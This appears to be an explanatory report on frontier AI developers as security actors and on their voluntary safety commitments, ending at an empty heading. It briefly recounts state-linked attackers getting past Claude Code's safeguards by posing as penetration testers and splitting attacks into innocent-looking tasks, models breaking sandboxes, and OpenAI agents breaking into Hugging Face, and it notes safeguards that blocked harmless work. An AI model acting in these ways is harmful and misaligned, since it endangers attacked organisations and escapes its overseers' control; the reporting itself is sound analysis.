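# Frontier AI developers as security actors, and whether they can credibly regulate themselves

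## The companies, their promises and the three questions

A frontier developer is one of the handful of companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models can now find software flaws that earlier scrutiny missed and give real help with some laboratory biology, so a developer's choice of customers affects the security of people who have never dealt with the company. No law gave the companies this role, and they wrote most of the rules they follow in it.

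### Who the developers are and what their models can do

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three largest American developers, all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period, so the frontier developers are not all American. Meta is usually included too. For example, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that year by mid-November, 12 of them from the previous six weeks. The group has no clear boundary, and its membership can change when a company stops advancing.

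The best evidence on capability comes from cyber security, where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program and an exploit is working code that does so. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, announced a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, which gives that figure some outside support. International Business Times Australia, in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, cautions that independent verification of the other results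 is limited. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence because some of them may have been in the model's training data. Capability in biology looks lower. In its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 could not replace such experts either. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision and quotes the test results. Graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although 13 of 16 participants in one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the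 model.

### Weights and restricted release

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then run these "open-weight" models and try to train away their refusals. The November flagship models on TecAdmin's list are all closed. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, so the developer can filter, log or refuse those requests.

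That control lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the most advanced American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them for its own purposes. It also thought that developing even the option to secure some weights against state-level attackers could take years, because it is hard to protect a model while many untrusted people are using it.

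Restricted release means offering a dangerous capability only to customers the developer has vetted, and deciding what they may use it for. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone may use Fable, but classifiers, which are programs that screen each exchange, stop it from helping with penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. A less capable Claude model answers those requests instead. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for it through one of two verification programmes, for cyber security or for the life sciences. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos inside a code-scanning product without joining the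 cyber programme.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the split exists because people could misuse such capabilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a similar arrangement, with two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers.

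Anthropic chose the safety margin for blocking requests and then decided when to narrow it. In September it said it was accepting blocks on harmless work to get a wider margin. In early testing it recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is as robust as before. That may well be right, since many of the earlier blocked requests were harmless.

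### What a safety framework contains

Developers explain such choices by citing a safety framework, a published policy that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the twelve frameworks into nine components.

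| Component | What the company sets down | Policies containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will keep unauthorised people from the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will stop users from reaching dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
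| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | How its tests will avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test, and how often | 9 |
| Accountability | Who, inside or outside, will oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The count records only whether a promise is present, so a firm rule and a loose intention score the same. Every company also kept the power to rewrite its text.

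Under its framework, OpenAI tests a model in each risk area and compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then promises to hold back deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then be in place even during development. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating and still released it to vetted customers. The policy allows this because a Critical rating requires safeguards but does not forbid release. But OpenAI itself ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were enough.

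Outside readers find it hard to tell where the thresholds lie. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's decisions are mostly good but complains that nobody knows which test score would have triggered the next biology threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly finds the twelve companies' commitments vague enough that an outsider struggles to determine whether a company has kept them.

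### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. The first large set came on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments at the White House (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) followed in September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

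The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) holds the text. The companies promised to

1. have testers inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
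4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop ways for people to tell when a model made a sound or an image;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what the safety tests found;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as publishing a report on a new model. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken others, such as the promise to give priority to research. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and everything else then released. Companies were to protect model weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets, a commercial standard probably lower than the one CSET had in mind for state-level thieves. The companies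 intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the Biden administration presented them as a first step towards binding law.

The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The number later rose to twenty. Their text, which AGORA reproduces under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), carries over all eight White House items as "current best practices" and then goes a good deal further. Each company undertook to

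- assess the risks of its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds;
- assign people and resources to carrying this out;
- tell the public how it was doing so, and what part outsiders played in checking.

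Every signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

The 2023 text had no equivalent of the promise to stop. This promise is also the one most likely to cost money, and the signatories kept some discretion over it. Each company set its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". Each could change its approach if it publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive information where disclosure would do more harm than good. Doubts arose immediately. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four developers who had agreed to pre-release testing of their models at the 2023 Bletchley summit had yet to give the British institute access. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that political attention had shifted to the benefits of AI by the Paris meeting.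 More pledges followed in 2026, including the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the Accord), which technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September.

### Who writes the rules and who can punish

Under self-regulation, an industry's members write and apply their own rules. American films, for example, are rated by a body that the big studios set up, and no law requires producers to submit their films. Under delegated self-regulation, a public regulator can approve or override the industry's rules and punish companies that break them. British television advertising works roughly this way. An industry-funded body handles complaints under a code that advertisers and broadcasters helped write, while Ofcom, the state's communications regulator, must approve the code and can fine broadcasters. Under public regulation, the state writes and applies the rules itself,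 as when a health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen.

The 2023 and 2024 commitments were self-regulation, even though governments convened the meetings and announced the results, because no regulator gained the power to overrule or punish a signatory. A safety framework that a single company writes and adopts on its own is a narrower form still. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law leaves much of the content to the company, so it looks like a step towards delegated self-regulation.

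### Power, credibility and right

People who argue about these companies often run together three questions that need different evidence.

The question of power is whether a developer is a security actor and, if so, how its power compares with a state's. A security actor is a body whose own decisions materially change how exposed others are to attack or large-scale harm. Test results and access lists are relevant evidence.

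A commitment is credible if others have reason to expect a company to keep it even when the company would gain from breaking it. Credibility is a pressing issue because of governance lag, the gap between what a technology can do and what public authorities know, are allowed to do or are able to do about it. Compliance, meaning conduct that matches the promise, is evidence of credibility, though weak evidence if keeping the promise required no sacrifice. Enforcement, in which someone detects a breach, judges it and penalizes it, would be stronger support.

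The question of right is about legitimacy, which here means the right to decide for others. Having that right is different from having the power to decide for them or being widely accepted.

OpenAI clearly has the power to decide which defenders get GPT-6 Cyber, but its right to do so is less certain. Some security researchers object that the limits on the Daybreak Blue tier leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI itself writes on its *Daybreak* page that "Frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." The company can fairly reply that it built the model and that sellers of dangerous tools ordinarily may, and sometimes must, choose their customers. It is much less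 clear whether that freedom extends to deciding which hospitals and power companies can search their own systems with the best available tool, and measuring the model's ability will not settle the question.

A company can also keep its word about a decision it was not entitled to make. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public with guardrails it considered good enough. If it was right about the guardrails, it did what it had said it would do. But an organisation that had wanted the model months earlier, to look for security flaws in its own software, had no say in that condition and nobody to appeal to.

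A legislature could license a developer to vet buyers of dangerous capabilities, which would largely give it the right to do so, but the developer might still relax its checks once a rival released a model first. A small laboratory well behind the frontier could keep a strict framework for years without anyone's safety depending on it. Critics who ask who appointed a developer as gatekeeper therefore need an answer other than its good compliance record, though the lack of any appointment does not show that it will break its promises.

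## What would make a company a security actor

To be a security actor, a company must make its own decisions, and those decisions must materially change other people's exposure to security risks. Choosing its customers is not enough by itself. A telephone company that taps a line under a court order affects someone's security, but the court made the decision. A laboratory that withholds a model no better than three free ones makes its own decision but leaves everyone about as exposed as before. The test in each case is therefore what would have happened to people outside the company if it had decided differently.

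Five functions make that easier to check. A company need not perform all of them to count.

| Function | Evidence that a company performs it | Nearest equivalent in a state |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an offensive or defensive capability | Outside tests, or flaws that the software's makers confirm and fix | A signals-intelligence or cyber-defence agency |
| Controlling access to it | Records of whom the company admitted, refused or cut off | An export-licensing office |
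| Gathering threat intelligence | Reports on attackers that victims or other investigators can corroborate | An intelligence service |
| Deciding what to disclose | Findings that the company published, held back or shared with a few | The American interagency board that chooses between reporting a software flaw and keeping it for spying |
| Being itself a source of attacks | An intrusion that investigators trace to the company's own systems | A military cyber command |

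Many companies met this test long before frontier AI. Microsoft decides when to repair the operating system most offices use, and antivirus firms have tracked foreign spies for years. The test is therefore fairly easy to meet, and meeting it does not make a company comparable to a state.

### The argument that developers resemble states

The political scientist Ian Bremmer made the best-known version of the stronger claim in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they write and enforce the rules there and governments often cannot. In a "technopolar" order, such companies shape world politics alongside states. His opening example was Facebook and Twitter suspending a sitting president's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In 2023 Bremmer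 and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman extended the argument to AI developers in "The AI Power Paradox", and concluded that governments would have to include the companies in making the rules.

Applied to security, the argument needs four premises:

1. People and governments depend on digital systems for a large part of their security.
2. A few developers can attack or defend those systems in ways that most states cannot.
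3. The developers decide for themselves how to use that ability and who else may have it.
4. No state can readily overrule or replace them.

Dependence on digital systems is hard to dispute. The claim about superior ability is plausible for most states, but extending it to the United States or China would require knowing what their agencies keep secret. Whether developers decide for themselves must be judged case by case. The comparison depends on this last premise, because a company that a government can overrule or replace at will is little more than an important contractor.

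Bremmer's word "sovereignty" is stronger than most scholars of international relations would use. Scholars of private authority, a field that took shape around Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter's *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999), hold that firms can make rules that others accept across borders without becoming states. Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) separates authority that states delegate from "entrepreneurial" authority, where a private body drafts rules on its own initiative and others choose to follow them. A developer's access programme looks like entrepreneurial authority, since applicants accept the company's terms in order to use the model.

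Work on private force sets a more demanding standard. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) describes how European states licensed privateers, hired foreign soldiers and chartered armed trading companies, then largely ended these practices in the nineteenth century. One such company, the English East India Company, governed territory and waged war, which no AI developer does. Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005), on modern military contractors, is a closer comparison. She found that when private firms supply force, control over its use shifts between people and institutions, even where the state as a whole gains strength. That suggests focusing more on which decisions have moved to a developer than on its overall power.

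### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made one such decision in April 2026. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and that the company would not release the model broadly. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that Anthropic decided this alone and that no regulator had authority to require it. Instead of a broad release, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations early access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar, and committed $100 million to the work.

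The eleven named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Around forty other organisations also got the model. Anthropic itself decided who met the general criterion of being responsible for building or maintaining critical software. The criterion is sensible, because a repair to a widely used browser or operating system protects people who never hear of the project. But all eleven named partners are American, and a foreign hospital or power company that wanted to search its own systems for flaws had to wait for whatever repairs the partners passed on.

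The best outside evidence that the capability was real came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, and got through 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no active defenders and fewer alarms than a real company's, so the institute could not say whether the model would defeat a well-guarded target. Even so, a general release in April would have given any criminal who paid for access a tool that could take over at least some weakly defended networks.

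The effect probably lasted only months, since Fable 5 reached the public in June and GPT-6 Cyber reached OpenAI's vetted customers in November. Anthropic's control of access was also imperfect from early on. Just Security mentions reports from within weeks of the announcement that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models. Bloomberg, which broke the story, traced the access to an outside vendor's environment. If that is right, limiting access to a few dozen vetted organisations still left security dependent on outside contractors.

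The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American government networks. In April it was using Mythos Preview while its parent department insisted that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reports in June described the NSA using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes to be preparation for offensive operations. Anthropic resembled an arms supplier more than a state in this case, because it decided to supply the tool, within limits it tried to negotiate, and the agency chose the targets.

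### Codebreaking research and who hears of it

Disclosure gives developers a different kind of influence, and the events around 1 December 2026 are the clearest example. News coverage of them often merged three things: research papers that Anthropic published, unpublished findings that companies gave to the government, and a reported request to stop looking.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without the key. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations vastly faster, could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, in 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids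 of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic patterns that make the calculations efficient.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped find. One describes a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the problems behind both standards and is "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods. That means the computation it needs grows more slowly as keys get longer, so it would become faster than the older methods at some enormous key size. At the sizes people use, it is much slower, as Anthropic acknowledged in remarks that appear in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

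Outside cryptographers broadly agreed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which formed the day before publication and examined the work with Anthropic's encouragement, judged that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far from feasible. It called the scale "galactic", according to ABC News' *Do not ignore this* (2026). The group also expected improvements soon. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and combining schemes built on different mathematics, and it asked NIST to standardise more varied alternatives, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

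A mathematically interesting result with no practical use would not normally make its publisher a security actor, but the way this news came out had its own effects. Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and some cryptographers. An unexplained link then set off rumours that AI had broken the encryption behind banking, and speculation continued through the weekend. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, ended up reassuring the public himself that Bitcoin and Ethereum were not affected. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", which is a fair complaint. Giving defenders an early look is good practice, but somebody has to be ready to speak publicly once the news gets out.

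Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It wrote that this, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as quoted in an Associated Press story that WPXI ran as *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

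The two sentences disagree less than they seem to. The NSA included quantum computers in the threat it described, and it was writing for the operators of military and classified networks, who must protect secrets for decades. It warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. The joint statement was meant for everyone and rules out only a danger that is both immediate and widespread. It is consistent with a slow danger, or a serious one confined to a few systems.

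The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods that it had never approved for national security systems and left the lattice standards unchanged, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*. The agency did not announce that anyone had broken a particular algorithm. Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times reported that it did not, and that private breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted it. If so, the public has not seen the findings that worried the government most. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave this some support when he wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal."

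The New York Times reported on 3 December, according to *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026), that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor either company has confirmed or denied the request. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Financial Times had the same story, that OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptography work, and that the NSA had for months been running its own AI-assisted tests of cryptographic standards and keeping the results secret.

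If the report is accurate, it is good evidence that the NSA regarded the companies' work as a serious capability. It is weaker evidence that the companies had overtaken the agency, since outsiders cannot compare the companies' findings with the NSA's secret ones. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It might therefore welcome a new weakness known only to itself and two cooperative companies.

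The companies' disclosures appear to have changed what others did. Eight technology firms publicly backed the government's guidance, and Cloudflare brought its target for completing the switch forward to 2027, according to Cornelißen. But an executive order from June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable government systems, so the disclosures sped up a change that governments had already begun for other reasons. Keeping the findings secret would also have been risky because, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes, thieves might steal any codebreaking algorithm that a laboratory discovers.

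### Catching state-linked attackers

Developers also see attacks in progress, because some attackers are their customers. In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. At the time, OpenAI judged that its models gave such groups only limited, incremental help.

AI gave more help to GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported on that November. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that they were a legitimate firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number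 of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

Most of that work is similar to what an intelligence service does. Anthropic had an advantage over such a service because it could read the attackers' instructions to the model without intercepting anything. Private firms have also publicly blamed foreign governments before. In 2013, the security company Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of hacking.

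Anthropic, however, could see only what happened on its own service. It could not search the attackers' other machines, arrest anybody or impose sanctions, and a banned group can move to a rival's model or to an open-weight one. Security researchers also complained that the report lacked the technical traces others would need to confirm the account or look for the same intruders. The public therefore has to rely on Anthropic's word for the attribution and for the 80 to 90% figure. Still, the bans very likely spared some organisations further trouble.

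### The comparison with Ukraine

Two companies had taken on comparable roles during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hours before the invasion in February 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks, alerted the government and updated its antivirus product within about three hours. It later helped move Ukrainian government data to servers abroad. SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service within hours of a Ukrainian minister's public appeal, and Ukrainian forces came to depend on it. That September, SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, declined an urgent request to extend coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships with naval drones.

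Musk's refusal is the strongest example of private security power in these cases, because his decision shaped a military operation by a state at war that had no ready substitute for Starlink. Anthropic and OpenAI have done nothing so direct, though a developer might come close if an army used its model for targeting or cyber operations. Starlink service in Ukraine began as a favour, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX to provide it, which gave the American government more say over it.

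### What states can still do to the companies

Many scholars would reject the comparison with states outright, with good reason. Under Max Weber's standard definition, a state is the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, made a similar argument in reply to Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* in 2021. Companies cannot tax, conscript or imprison anyone, and their offices, staff and bank accounts are all inside some state's borders. A developer's most severe penalty is to close an account. Even its own rules are binding only because of contract law, which states make and courts apply.

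Events in 2026 gave this objection considerable support. In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off and to force its suppliers to do the same, as Axios reported. In June the Trump administration briefly shut foreigners out of Mythos, including some who had built it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That same month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a release. In August officials told the largest developers that the government would review new models. Just Security had written in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. That may have been right about the government's statutory authority, but it underestimated what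 Washington could do without such authority.

The Cairo Review goes further, arguing that Anthropic had already "conceded the central premise behind state control" when it announced that a model was too dangerous for general sale. The more convincingly a developer claims to hold something vital to national security, the stronger the government's case for taking charge of it. The essay expects private ownership to continue under growing state direction, with classified work, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It also points to the cloud companies that host the models. Amazon Web Services reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so a developer may depend on the cooperation of a larger firm as well as its government. In China, the state can already steer developers through registration rules, security reviews, influence over computing supplies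 and party channels, so the idea of independent corporate power fits even less well there.

All this largely refutes the premise that no state can overrule a developer, at least for the developer's home state. The rest of the argument holds up better, because Washington can stop a developer but cannot quickly do the developer's work itself. The government often made requests when it might have been expected to give orders, and it needed the companies' knowledge to decide what to request. In the joint statement of 2 December, the three agencies said they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The NSA kept using Mythos while the Pentagon tried to cut off its maker. This dependence had been building for some time. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* reports that by July 2025 every American intelligence agency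 was using the developers' models widely, though many lagged far behind the latest public versions because they insisted on building their own software around the models.

Most governments cannot even stop a developer. Kenya and Portugal, for example, have no Pentagon contracts to cancel, and they had no say when the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos. For such countries, the developer and the US government together hold the relevant power, and it makes little practical difference which of them refuses access.

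### Which functions compare

AI developers most resemble states in how they handle disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI held findings about other people's encryption and chose what to publish and whom to tell first, much as an intelligence agency does with a flaw it has found. Judging by British test results and the fixes that software makers have shipped, the companies' ability to find and exploit software flaws also compares well with that of most states. Whether it matches the ability of the NSA or its Chinese counterpart is unknown.

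As long as a developer controls access to its models, that control works like export licensing. But the developer cannot penalize someone who obtains an equivalent model elsewhere, and its home government can overrule it. In threat intelligence, the companies do one part of an agency's job, sometimes better than the agency could, but lack the means to do the rest.

Developers have also been a source of attacks, most seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. That breach was closer to an industrial accident than to a state's deliberate cyber operation, though the damage may be similar. No AI developer is known to have deliberately attacked anybody to get its way, and none can compel obedience, govern a territory or make law. Anthropic and OpenAI are still security actors by any reasonable reading of the term. They are comparable to states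 in a few important functions, which they can perform only as long as the American government lets them.

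## In what sense governments lag behind

Washington overruled developers several times in 2026, so it may seem odd to complain that governments cannot keep up with AI. Both can be true, because governance lag covers at least four different shortages:

- lack of information, where officials do not know what a model can do or how well its safeguards work;
- lack of legal power, where officials know enough but no law lets them act;
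- lack of staff and computing, where the law allows action but the agency cannot do the work;
- lack of will, where officials could act and choose not to.

Each kind of lag needs its own remedy. War on the Rocks, for example, argues that an agency that tests models also needs legal authority to act on the results, and that without a credible evaluator, remedies imposed under that authority would not be based on sound findings.

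### Two older accounts of the problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He cites a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much and advised making decisions that would be easy to correct later.

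The "pacing problem" is that institutions change too slowly to keep up with technology. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, set it out in the opening chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argues that many laws are written as if technology stood still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have been slowing down.

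Collingridge's dilemma starts from a lack of information, and Marchant's problem comes mostly from a lack of usable law. Neither account really covers the case where a government understands a technology and could control it but prefers not to.

### What the government did in June and July 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the NSA would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back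 from that release, not from public release as some accounts do, so officials could see a model well before the public did.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing one. According to Axios, a White House official cited this in July as a bar on licensing. That reading is generous, because the disclaimer covers only one section and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under existing law. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, using what it said was one of those powers.

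Accounts of the next few weeks disagree on the dates. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places the department's second letter one week after the first but gives dates two weeks apart. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the duration of the controls at two weeks, and S&P Global (2026) puts it at about two and a half. Official and company statements establish nearly all of the sequence, and Axios provides the date of the last step.

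| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
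| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for about a day longer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off Americans as well.

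OpenAI received a request, not a formal order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, first released the models to a small group whose names it shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 members, all government-approved. Techopedia relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval, which, if true, would make the request closer to an order.

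### What officials knew

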